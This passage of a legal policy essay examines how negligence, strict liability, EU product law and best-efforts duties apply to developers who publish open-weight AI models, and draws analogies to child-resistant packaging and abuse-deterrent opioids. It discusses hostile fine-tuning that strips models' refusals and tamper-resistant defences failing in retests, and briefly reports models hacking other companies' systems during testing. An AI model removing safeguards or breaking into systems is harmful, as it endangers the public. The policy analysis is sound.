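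Developers also have options between publishing a model and withholding it. In 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 first and held back the larger ones for a time. Ramakrishnan describes a similar approach from 2026, in which Anthropic gave a powerful closed model to selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before wider release.

Adding such an option can change the result of the Hand test. In the invented disaster at 1 in 1,000, the developer should filter the data and withhold the weights. But suppose it could instead give the weights to security researchers three months before everyone else. This would cost $3 million in delayed benefits and prevent 40% of the remaining $30 million of harm, leaving $18 million. Withholding the weights permanently would then prevent another $16.2 million of harm but cost the remaining $17 million of benefits,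 so the developer may publish after the delay. However, the weights could leak during early access, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The paper relies on the tugboat case. If courts ask what is reasonable and not just what is common, a document describing reasonable practice may count against a developer that ignored it, even though no statute required the developer to follow it.

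Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A victim's expert is also more persuasive when citing a published standard than when offering only a personal opinion.

A standard is strongest as evidence of reasonable care when most of the industry follows it, and Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for releasing weights. Without one, the NIST framework is closer to an expert's opinion, which a jury can reject. *The T. J. Hooper* doesn't give the framework more weight, because Judge Hand imposed a duty to carry radios on the grounds that they were cheap and useful, without relying on a written standard.

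General standards also don't specify how much tampering a safeguard should withstand. A developer can identify, measure and manage its risks, as a general framework recommends, and still not know whether to aim for resistance to 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning or 5,000. Kierans and colleagues elsewhere describe the framework as having "potential legal weight", which is more accurate than saying it already has legal force.

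A company's own promises may be more useful to a plaintiff. If Meta skipped a test that its framework required, a jury would want to know why. American courts often admit a company's internal safety rules as evidence, although breaking one is not automatically negligent. This gives company lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

A common practice could still develop. If most developers began to publish results like OpenAI's, a developer that released a powerful model without testing an altered copy would find that choice hard to defend. But if everyone releases models with trained refusals as their only safeguard, the company in the poisoning case can argue that it followed normal practice, and the family will have to persuade the jury that the whole industry is careless.

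### Making developers pay without proof of fault

Some scholars would avoid these disputes by holding developers strictly liable, as courts already do for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite.

Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI should be treated as an ultrahazardous activity, subject to strict liability. He wrote after OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during testing. Developers describe their own models as increasingly good at hacking, and the safeguards on those models are bound to be imperfect. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to interpret the latest research to decide what a careful design looks like. Companies also could not leave strangers to pay for the damage.

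The argument seems to fit open weights well, because nobody knows how to make their safeguards permanent. But Porcaro suggests holding liable the model's user and the company that hosts it, which would leave out someone who only publishes the weights. He also acknowledges that the existing rule has traditionally covered injuries and damaged property, not stolen data or money.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes a broader case, which Ramakrishnan summarises and disputes. He says that courts in negligence cases consider only whether the defendant took proper precautions, not whether it should have engaged in the activity at all. On this view, if a model causes harm that no known precaution could have prevented, the developer was not negligent and the victim gets no compensation. Weil is mainly concerned with models that behave in ways nobody predicted, but his argument applies equally to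 safeguards that nobody can make durable.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a ball flew out of a cricket ground and hit a woman in the street. Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. The woman lost because balls rarely left the ground and the chance of hitting anyone was very small.

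These cases show that "no safeguard would have worked" is not a complete defence. They help the poisoning victim's family less than Ramakrishnan's argument suggests, because a drug that nobody should take is very different from a model that millions of people use for harmless work. Ramakrishnan also notes that the Third Restatement allows judges to reject, on policy grounds, claims that merely making a product was negligent. He expects few judges to do this for a dangerous AI model.

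### The public benefits that a developer doesn't collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for the harm while other people enjoyed most of the benefits. This objection is especially strong for open weights, because the developer gives them away.

The invented disaster shows how strict liability could go wrong. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, publishing the filtered model creates $2.7 million more expected harm than withholding it and gives the public $20 million of benefits. Suppose the developer itself gains only $2 million from publishing. Under strict liability, it would keep the weights private because its expected damages of $2.7 million would exceed that gain. The public would lose $20 million of benefits to avoid $2.7 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the developer could publish without expecting to pay damages, because it had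 taken reasonable care. But if the disaster happened, the victims would receive nothing from the developer.

One answer to Ramakrishnan is that a business should close if it can't pay for the damage it does. An English judge said much the same in *Powell v Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam traction engine burned a haystack. Ramakrishnan responds that liability has probably driven useful products, including vaccines, off the market.

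Weil answers that the government should subsidise AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could set the right amounts for a technology with so many uses. A general subsidy would also leave the developer's detailed choices unchanged. Suppose a government gave every publisher of open weights $10 million. A developer facing strict liability would still have a reason to remove virology that vaccine researchers need, because removing it would reduce the developer's expected damages without affecting the $10 million. The subsidy would have to reward leaving that knowledge in, and somebody would have to decide when doing so was worth the risk.

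A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw in hacking. A model that can attack a power grid unaided is plainly dangerous, but one that finds mistakes in complicated software is useful to both attackers and defenders. Judges would have to weigh the risks and benefits to decide which capabilities the rule covered, and they could do this more openly under negligence. The balance may also change once many models can find such mistakes, because publishing another might then help defenders more than attackers.

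The objection is weaker for biological weapons, where few people need the dangerous knowledge and the harm could be enormous. Even there, strict liability works poorly when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Probability of disaster | Expected public harm | Expected payment under strict liability |
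|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

The public would want the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Upgrading from basic to advanced would cost it $40 million and reduce its expected payment by only $25 million, because it can never pay more than the $5 billion it owns.

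Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the better programmes, because taking reasonable care might free it from liability altogether. On these figures, that is true only of the advanced programme. Suppose a court would certainly find the basic programme negligent. Upgrading to the advanced one could save the developer up to $50 million, which makes the upgrade worthwhile if the chance that a court would excuse the developer is better than about 60%. The comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and can't save more than $50 million in damages, so a developer that cared only about lawsuits would reject it under either rule.

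Negligence claims have another advantage over strict liability. To prove fault, a plaintiff has to find out what the developer knew and which precautions it rejected, and this can expose dangerous practices to regulators and the public. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court. But a company that expects plaintiffs to search its records also has a reason not to create them.

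### Why a developer might prefer not to know

The Hand test can require a developer to run tests as well as to install safeguards. The experts described earlier thought the probability of disaster was 1 in 10,000, with a 5% chance that it was really 1 in 200. Suppose a hostile fine-tuning test costing $200,000 would show which figure was right. Without the test, the developer would publish the filtered model.

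If the test confirmed the higher risk, the developer would withhold the weights, preventing $135 million of expected harm and forgoing $20 million in public benefits, for a net gain of $115 million. There is a 5% chance of that result, so the test is worth about $5.75 million to the public, nearly 29 times its cost. Real tests are less conclusive, but even a much less accurate one would be worth running, so a developer that skipped it would be careless.

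A developer may still have an interest in not testing, because a company that never runs a test has no bad result for a plaintiff to find. The developer can use its tests as proof that it was careful, but a plaintiff can use them to show that it foresaw the danger and, as Ramakrishnan notes, that its product caused the harm. If the developer knew of the danger and went ahead anyway, a jury may award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

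The same problem has appeared in lawsuits over toxic chemicals for decades, but the makers of chemicals, cars and many consumer goods also answer to regulators, who can demand tests or order recalls. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face no comparable system in the United States, so they have less to lose by staying ignorant of risks. Their ignorance also does more harm, because most of the people able to investigate advanced models work for the developers.

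Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. A victim would no longer need the developer's records to prove carelessness, but would still need evidence that the model caused the harm. Juries would also still award larger damages against a company that knew about a danger and ignored it. Abolishing punitive damages would remove companies' fear of those larger awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to be careful.

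OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss despite the risk of lawsuits, but the results supported the release and would help its lawyers in court. A developer faces a harder choice if its test shows, a few weeks before a planned launch, that an altered copy would be dangerous. It can delay the launch, or release the model and hope that the test never comes to light. A lawyer who foresaw that choice might advise against running the test.

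Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally. He doubts that these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate their models before anyone is hurt.

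## What do "state of the art" and "best efforts" require when the methods are experimental?

Legislators who require developers to investigate their models must also decide what developers should do about the weaknesses they find. Naming a particular safeguard is risky, because it may fail before the law takes effect. Lawyers usually use a flexible phrase instead, such as "state of the art" or "best efforts". The meaning of both phrases varies between laws, and some versions would allow a release that others would forbid.

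### Three levels in German law

German law has three phrases for a duty to keep up with technology. The Federal Constitutional Court compared them in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), in which the owner of a farm within a mile of a nuclear reactor site sued to have the reactor's permit revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for this type of reactor. The Constitutional Court found the wording precise enough and explained how it differed from the other two phrases, which are less strict.

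- **Generally accepted rules of technology.** An authority only has to find out what most practising engineers think. This is fairly easy, but majority opinion lags behind new developments.
- **State of the art.** A method can qualify before most engineers have recognised it or confirmed it in practice. Authorities and courts then have more trouble establishing the facts. Germany's main anti-pollution statute applies the phrase to advanced methods whose practical suitability appears assured.
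- **State of science and technology.** The latest scientific knowledge determines which precautions are necessary. The court held that if engineers cannot yet build a necessary precaution, the authority must refuse the permit.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests comes closest to a generally accepted rule. A large developer that published a chat model without this training would depart from what most of its competitors do. But engineers accept refusal training as protection against people who type harmful requests, not against people who retrain the model. A law at the first level would therefore require refusal training but nothing that resists tampering.

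Filtering the pretraining data fits the second level, at least for biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filter needed little compute and resisted long attacks. Few developers filter their data this way, but the second level does not require wide use. A developer could still argue that the method's practical suitability does not appear assured, because the main evidence comes from the team that built the filter and tested it on fairly small models. A successful independent test on a large model would make that argument much weaker. Filtering is still at the research stage for hacking, where it would also remove ordinary programming knowledge.

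Tamper-resistant training is only at the third level. Researchers have published the methods, but RepNoise and TAR failed when outsiders retested them, and PATCHER's better results come from its own developers. The practical suitability of such training therefore does not appear assured.

The strictest duty would probably prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous model at all, because under the *Kalkar* reasoning an unsolved safety problem counts against the applicant. It would not require the developer to use TAR, because the state of science includes the experiments in which TAR failed as well as the paper that introduced it.

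The Federal Constitutional Court accepted some residual risk. An authority may grant a permit even though nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty, but the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still when the harm would be more serious. Under this standard, refusals alone might be enough for a model that could at most help someone write a fraudulent email, but a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would not pass unless the developer had found a way to leave that knowledge out.

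### A duty that changes while its wording stays the same

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires anyone who handles personal data to provide a level of security appropriate to the risk. In choosing measures, they must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of their data processing, and the likelihood and severity of any harm to people.

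In practice, an organisation must consider the measures that are state of the art and adopt those that are appropriate given their cost and the risk. A village choir with a list of phone numbers needs much less protection than a hospital with a million patient records. An encryption method that was adequate in 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, may be inadequate now, even though the text of Article 32 is the same. Organisations must also test their security regularly where appropriate.

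*VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) arose after hackers broke into the Bulgarian tax agency and published data about more than six million people. The European Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inappropriate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate.

This approach would be workable for open weights. The family of the poisoned colleague could not win just by showing that a hobbyist had removed the model's refusals, but the company would have to produce its tests and explain its choices. The company could reasonably reject a defence like TAR, which badly damaged the model's ordinary abilities. A legislature that copied Article 32 should explicitly mention such loss of ability, because "costs of implementation" might be read to cover only what the developer spends.

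The comparison does not hold after release, because a developer cannot replace a safeguard in copies on other people's machines. A hospital can replace outdated encryption, and Article 32 requires it to keep its security appropriate for as long as it holds the data. For open weights, the duty could become stricter only for later releases. If somebody proved in June that a new defence worked, a developer would have to consider it for a model published in July, but could not add it to copies already downloaded of a model published in May.

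### American law usually requires a better design

In product liability, the available technology helps determine whether the product itself was defective. Under section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's Restatement on products liability (1998), a claimant alleging defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant does not need a working prototype, because an expert can testify that the manufacturer could have adopted the design when it sold the product. But an alternative does not qualify if it would introduce other dangers that are just as serious.

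If a court treated the model as a product, which is uncertain, the family could propose one of the following designs:

- **Tamper-resistant training.** The company would reply that TAR made a model more willing to comply with other harmful requests. The alternative would therefore have added a danger, and it would probably not have stopped the hobbyist anyway.
- **Filtered training data.** This is the family's best proposal, because it is affordable and seems to leave the model useful. They would still need an expert to explain why a method tested on biological threats would have worked for ordinary poisons.
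- **A hosted model.** The company would say that this is a different product. In *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson* (2008), a smoker with lung cancer argued that tobacco companies should have sold only low-tar cigarettes. New York's highest court rejected her claim because she had not shown that smokers would find them an acceptable substitute. A hospital that must keep its notes on its own computers may not accept a hosted model either.

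States differ on how much the claimant must prove. Under *Barker v. Lull* (1978), a claimant in California can win by showing that the design caused her injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Restatement also allows a court to find a design defective without a reasonable alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", but its example is an exploding cigar, which has almost no use, unlike a general-purpose model. In most states, a shortage of working safeguards therefore helps the developer, because the claimant has no better design to propose.

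### The EU's new product liability law

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, a product is judged by the safety that people are entitled to expect. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness or propose another design. The directive expressly counts software as a product. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses.

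The directive will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive will continue to apply to earlier ones. It is less clear which directive applies if a developer first publishes a model in November 2026 and the poisoner downloads it in 2027. "Placing on the market" means first making a product available in the EU, and lawyers could argue about whether the product is the model or each copy.

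The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so many open-weight releases may fall outside it. Its preamble describes such software as something users can freely use, modify and redistribute. Putting it in a public repository does not count as placing it on the market unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. A university that shares a model with other researchers is therefore probably exempt.

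A technology company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is in a weaker position, because supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge. The licence also matters. Meta has restricted its largest competitors' use of Llama, so Llama may not count as free and open-source software.

If a business builds an exempt model into a commercial product, anyone the product harms can sue the business but not the model's original developer. Andrew Ng wants a similar rule for all base models, but the EU's rule covers only non-commercial releases.

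A developer could also argue that weights are information rather than a product, because a file of weights is only a list of numbers. The preamble to the EU legislation does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software", as a product. However, it also counts companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. A court would probably be reluctant to treat a model as a product when a company hosts it but as information when the company publishes it.

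### Who made the altered model dangerous?

If the directive applies, the poisoned colleague's family must show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court would consider the model's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The legislators' examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. They also refer to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", a phrase that is hard to apply to a poisoning. The company could also argue that nobody is entitled to expect a model to stay safe after someone has deliberately retrained it.

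The family would cite the European Union's position on hacking, which is that a manufacturer's liability should not be reduced because a third party exploited a security weakness that made the product defective. Article 13 sets the general rule that a third party's act does not reduce liability for a defective product. A European court therefore could not leave the family to collect most of the award from the poisoner, as an American jury might. But the rule helps the family only if it first proves that the model was defective.

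The company would next argue that the defect arose after it released the model. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. The company would point out that the model still refused questions about poisons on that day, and that the hobbyist removed the refusals later. The family would reply that the model was defective from the start because anyone could remove its safeguard in minutes.

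An open licence could also increase the company's liability. Under the European Union's definition, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the manufacturer cannot use the timing defence for defects caused by a substantial modification within that control. Open licences expressly permit modification, so if a court read these provisions literally, developers with the most permissive licences would face the most liability.

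The company could answer that permission to improve a model is not consent to strip its safeguards, especially if the licence prohibits harmful use. It could also rely on the definition of a substantial modification. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a change qualifies only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that had predicted the removal of its model's refusals could therefore argue that the removal was not a substantial modification.

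### A known weakness with no cure

Under Article 11(1)(e) of the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence, and it seems designed for experimental technology.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the older directive. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that exists, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the producer actually knew. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a study that a researcher in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know about.

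Research on tampering is much easier to find because most of it is free to read online, including Casper and colleagues' warning that no safeguard survives enough fine-tuning. A developer therefore cannot claim that nobody could have discovered the weakness. The defence might cover an entirely new kind of attack, although a claimant would answer that the general danger was already known.

A developer might object that knowing about a weakness is useless if nobody can fix it. The Queen's Bench Division in England considered a similar problem in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. According to *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products*, there were 114 claimants, and specialists had known about the risk of infection since at least the 1970s. Scientists identified the virus in 1988, and the UK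 introduced screening tests in September 1991.

The judge found the infected blood defective and rejected the argument that the court had to consider whether the risk was avoidable. The law firm CMS explains in *The Hepatitis C case* that the development risk defence failed because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the infection in individual products. A developer of open weights has a weaker claim to this defence because it can test its own model before release.

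Later English judges have been less strict. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned a broken artificial hip, the judge said that whether a manufacturer could have avoided a risk may help determine what safety people are entitled to expect. The developer should therefore use the limits of current technology to argue that the model was not defective. If the court finds that it was, the development risk defence is unlikely to succeed. Courts in the EU do not have to follow either English decision, so the point remains open.

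The European defence at least gives developers little reason to avoid testing. A company that never attacked its own model would lose on the same published evidence as one that did. A court will also presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, though the defendant can rebut this presumption.

### Trying hard and succeeding

Contract lawyers have most clearly worked out what it means to promise an effort instead of a result. The principles for international commercial contracts from UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law, distinguish between the two duties. Under Article 5.1.4, a party with a duty of best efforts must do what "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would do.

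A distributor that promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000 has broken its contract. One that promises its best efforts to expand sales has no quota, but must advertise, visit customers and take any other steps a reasonable distributor would. The standard is higher for a specialist, so a leading AI laboratory could not defend itself by showing that it did as much as a three-person start-up would.

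Article 5.1.5 lists factors that help a court decide which duty the parties intended, including the wording, the price, the usual risk of failure, and how far the other party can influence the outcome. UNIDROIT illustrates the risk of failure with a space agency that agrees to put a satellite into orbit when 22% of past launches have failed. Nobody would expect the agency to guarantee success, so it only has to show the diligence required "in view of the present state of technology". Delivering 20 tons of steel on an agreed date involves no special risk, so it is a duty of result.

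Durable safeguards are much more like the satellite than the steel. No defence in Zloczower and colleagues' tests kept a model as safe as it was at release, so a developer that guaranteed success would be making an extraordinary promise. According to Trans-Lex, a database of international commercial law, parties may use best-efforts clauses to weaken a duty when they are uncertain whether it can be performed.

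One contract can contain both a duty of best efforts and a duty of result. In UNIDROIT's example, a firm repairing a machine owes best efforts for the general quality of its work but must replace certain parts. A developer could similarly owe best efforts to make its safeguards durable and a duty of result to run a specified test before release, since it controls whether it runs the test but not the outcome.

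### Does "best" mean more than "reasonable"?

UNIDROIT defines best efforts by what a reasonable person would do, so the word "best" adds very little. English judges have sometimes distinguished best endeavours from reasonable endeavours. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the judge thought that a promise of reasonable endeavours probably requires a party to take only one reasonable course, while best endeavours probably requires all of them. Best endeavours can also require a party to lose money. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), an airport had promised its best endeavours to promote a low-cost airline's services. The Court of Appeal held that the airport could not refuse to handle early and late flights just because it lost money on them.

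American courts distinguish less sharply between efforts clauses. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2017), Delaware's Supreme Court read both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" as duties to take all reasonable steps.

Under the English approach, a developer that owed reasonable efforts might satisfy the duty by filtering its pretraining data. One that owed best efforts might also have to add circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend alongside filtering, and test whether newer defences helped. It would not have to install a defence that ruined the model, since that would not be a reasonable course. A legislature that wants more than ordinary care should list the extra steps, because a court may decide that "best efforts" requires nothing more.

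### A developer whose defence fails in testing

Suppose a developer adds a published defence to a capable model a month before launch. The developer's engineers attack the model and find that 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning remove its refusals. The developer still releases the weights on schedule.

A developer with a duty to make refusals impossible to remove is liable however hard it tried. If the duty is to make them survive 200 steps, the developer has complied regardless of effort, even though an attacker needs only 100 more steps to remove them.

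Under a best-efforts duty, a breach depends on how the developer responded to the failed test, not on the failure alone. A space agency may have done its best even though its rocket exploded, but not if it found a leaking valve before launch and did not replace it with the spare it had. The developer should at least have tried other settings and looked at other defences. It could not filter the pretraining data a month before launch, but a court could ask why it had not done so at the beginning. If the developer had filtered the data and tried what a well-informed competitor would have tried, its preparation was probably good enough.

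The developer may still have been wrong to publish. Unlike the space agency, which has promised to launch for a customer who knows that the launch may fail, the developer has usually promised nobody that it will publish, and the people a criminal might hurt have not agreed to the risk. A legislature must therefore decide whether withholding the weights counts as one of the efforts it requires. If it doesn't, the developer can publish a dangerous model once it has run out of safeguards to try. If it does, a court has to compare the risks and benefits of the release, much as it would under the Hand test.

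### Are these phrases too vague to obey?

Developers cannot look up the state of the art in tamper resistance the way drivers can look up a speed limit. Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the state of the art already includes data filtering. This uncertainty is a serious objection to punishing a company for guessing wrong, especially a small developer that cannot afford much legal advice.

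The usual reply is that fixed methods go out of date. The Federal Constitutional Court thought rigid rules for reactors, if possible at all, would be a step backwards "at the expense of safety", and preferred to tolerate some legal uncertainty. Tamper resistance illustrates the danger. If a legislature had made TAR compulsory in late 2024, when its inventors' tests looked impressive, developers would have had to publish models that were poor at mathematics and still easy to alter. They would also have had less reason to look for something better.

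The reply is weaker for open weights than it was for reactors. At Kalkar, a licensing authority applied the vague phrase to a specific design before anyone could operate it, and could adjust the safety measures later. A developer that publishes weights without needing a permit may not learn what the phrase requires until somebody sues, and by then it cannot change the released model.

A vague duty is easier to obey when someone regularly explains what it currently requires. In Germany, the IT security association TeleTrusT publishes and updates a guide to the state of the art in computer security that companies can consult when choosing security measures. A similar guide for open-weight models could set out which subjects developers should filter, which defences independent testers have broken, and how long simulated attacks should last. It would need frequent revision, but revising a guide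 can be much faster than amending a statute.

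## How has the law handled other safety features that could be defeated?

American lawmakers have regulated safety features in pill bottles, opioid tablets, handguns, car exhausts and customer databases, even though people could defeat each feature or engineers had not yet shown that it worked. Two of the rules largely worked, one discouraged the technology it was meant to promote, and two had mixed results.

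### Pill bottles that some children can open

In the 1950s some manufacturers began putting safety caps on children's aspirin. The most popular early cap stayed on by friction, and many children who could not open it by hand used their teeth. Press-and-turn caps worked better, but few products had them when Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which now administers the Act, acknowledged in the Federal Register (1994) that officials wrote the original test before such packaging was in wide use.

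The current US rules, in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, require a package to be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but it does not have to keep all of them out. Before the CPSC requires such packaging for a substance, it must find that the packaging is technically feasible, practicable and appropriate. The CPSC cannot prescribe a particular design.

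The test uses children aged 42 to 51 months, who sit in pairs in a familiar place such as their nursery school. A tester gives each child a package and asks them to open it. After five minutes the tester opens another package in front of them without explaining how, tells them they may use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. The children may watch each other and discuss what they are doing. At least 85% must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten.

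Testers start with 50 children and add more only if the result is unclear. These are the limits for the full ten minutes:

| Children tested so far | Package passes | Test continues | Package fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | up to 5 open it | 6–14 | 15 or more |
| 100 | up to 15 | 16–24 | 25 or more |
| 150 | up to 25 | 26–34 | 35 or more |
| 200 | up to 40 | – | 41 or more |

This design makes it unlikely that an inadequate package will pass by luck. If 30% of all children could open a package, the chance that five or fewer of the first 50 would open it is below one in a thousand.

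Adults must also be able to use the package. At least 90 of 100 people aged 50 to 70 must open it within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) introduced testing with this age group. An adult who struggles with a cap may leave it off, so a bottle that is too hard to open can protect children less than an easier one.

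After the rules began, accidental poisoning deaths among American children under five fell from 216 in 1972 to 17 in 2018, according to Bragg (2025) in *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*. The number rose to 90 in 2023, but 66 of those deaths were in a category that covers narcotics. Feldman (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman*, blamed the recent increase on fentanyl, which drug dealers sell without child-resistant packaging.

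Researchers have tried to separate the effect of the packaging from that of other changes after 1972. Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, used a statistical model of death rates from 1964 to 1992 to estimate that the packaging cut children's deaths from swallowing prescription drugs by about 45%, or roughly 460 deaths. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), he worked for the CPSC, which had an interest in a good result. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compared poisonings before the rule with those two to three years after it, and estimated a reduction of 45% to 55% for baby aspirin.

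The economist Kip Viscusi disputed this in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, which found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. He called this a "lulling effect", in which parents who trusted the caps became careless. His result seriously challenges the aspirin estimate, because in a simple comparison of earlier and later years, a decline that had already begun can look like an effect of the caps. It is a weaker challenge to Rodgers's study, which covered deaths from different medicines over a much longer period.

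Good evidence shows that people bypass the packaging. In *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues (2020) questioned 4,496 callers to five poison centres. In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription medicines, the pills were already out of their original packaging when the child found them, often because an adult had moved them to a weekly pill organiser or left them out to take.

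The packaging rules show that a legislature can save lives by requiring a measured level of resistance, even if it is imperfect. But a child-resistant cap works by delaying the child, which gives a parent time to intervene, and nobody interrupts a person who is retraining a model at home. Three-year-olds today are also no better at opening bottles than those in 1996, so a design that passed then would probably still pass, whereas people who attack models learn from each other's work.

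### Opioid tablets that are harder to crush

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, faced more determined tampering. Some opioid tablets release their dose over many hours, and people who want the whole dose at once crush them to snort or inject. Manufacturers responded with tablets that are harder to crush or that contain a second drug to block the high if someone tampers with them.

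FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) describes the evidence a manufacturer needs to claim on a product's label that it deters abuse. The guidance is not binding and does not require companies to make such products. The FDA called the science "relatively new" and promised a flexible approach. It stated that "abuse-deterrent does not mean abuse-proof", because a painkiller must eventually release its drug into the patient.

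The guidance divides the evidence into four categories:

1. **Laboratory tests.** Chemists try to defeat the product with methods that range from simple to sophisticated, and record how much effort it takes. They can stop once they succeed.
2. **Drug release in the body.** Researchers measure how quickly the opioid enters the blood after someone has tampered with the product.
3. **Clinical tests of appeal.** Volunteers who use opioids recreationally rate how much they like the drug.
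4. **Studies after approval.** Researchers look for a real reduction in abuse, addiction, overdose and death.

The FDA recommends a statistical test for the volunteers' ratings. They use a scale from 0 to 100, on which 50 means they neither like nor dislike the drug. The manufacturer must reject the hypothesis that

$$\mu_C - \mu_T \leq \delta^*(\mu_C - 50)$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the average peak rating for a crushed ordinary opioid, $\mu_T$ is the average for the crushed new product, and $\delta^*$ is a fraction the manufacturer chooses before the study. If the ordinary drug scores 85 and $\delta^*$ is 0.3, the required margin is 0.3 × (85 − 50), or 10.5 points, so the new product must score convincingly below 74.5. The FDA did not set a minimum effect for all products, because it expected competition to improve them. A new product that resists manipulation less well than an approved one may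 not qualify for the label.

The FDA also expected that people might learn to defeat a technology over time, and reserved the right to demand label changes if they did, including removal of the claim. It asked manufacturers to describe their laboratory tests only in general terms on the label, so that the label would not serve as instructions for defeating the technology.

The best-known product is OxyContin, whose manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the original tablet in August 2010 with one that was harder to crush. *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (Cicero, Ellis and Surratt, 2012) reports a survey of more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before the change to 12.8% after 21 months. Among about 100 people questioned in more detail, 24% had found a way to defeat the new tablet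 and 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

Two groups of economists then compared American states. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that heroin deaths rose faster after 2010 in states where more people had misused OxyContin, and attributed a substantial share of the national increase to the new tablet. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) estimated that each prescription-opioid death the new tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death. The size of the effect is uncertain because states differed in other ways too, including how easily people could buy heroin. But the timing and the interviews are also consistent with people switching from OxyContin to heroin.

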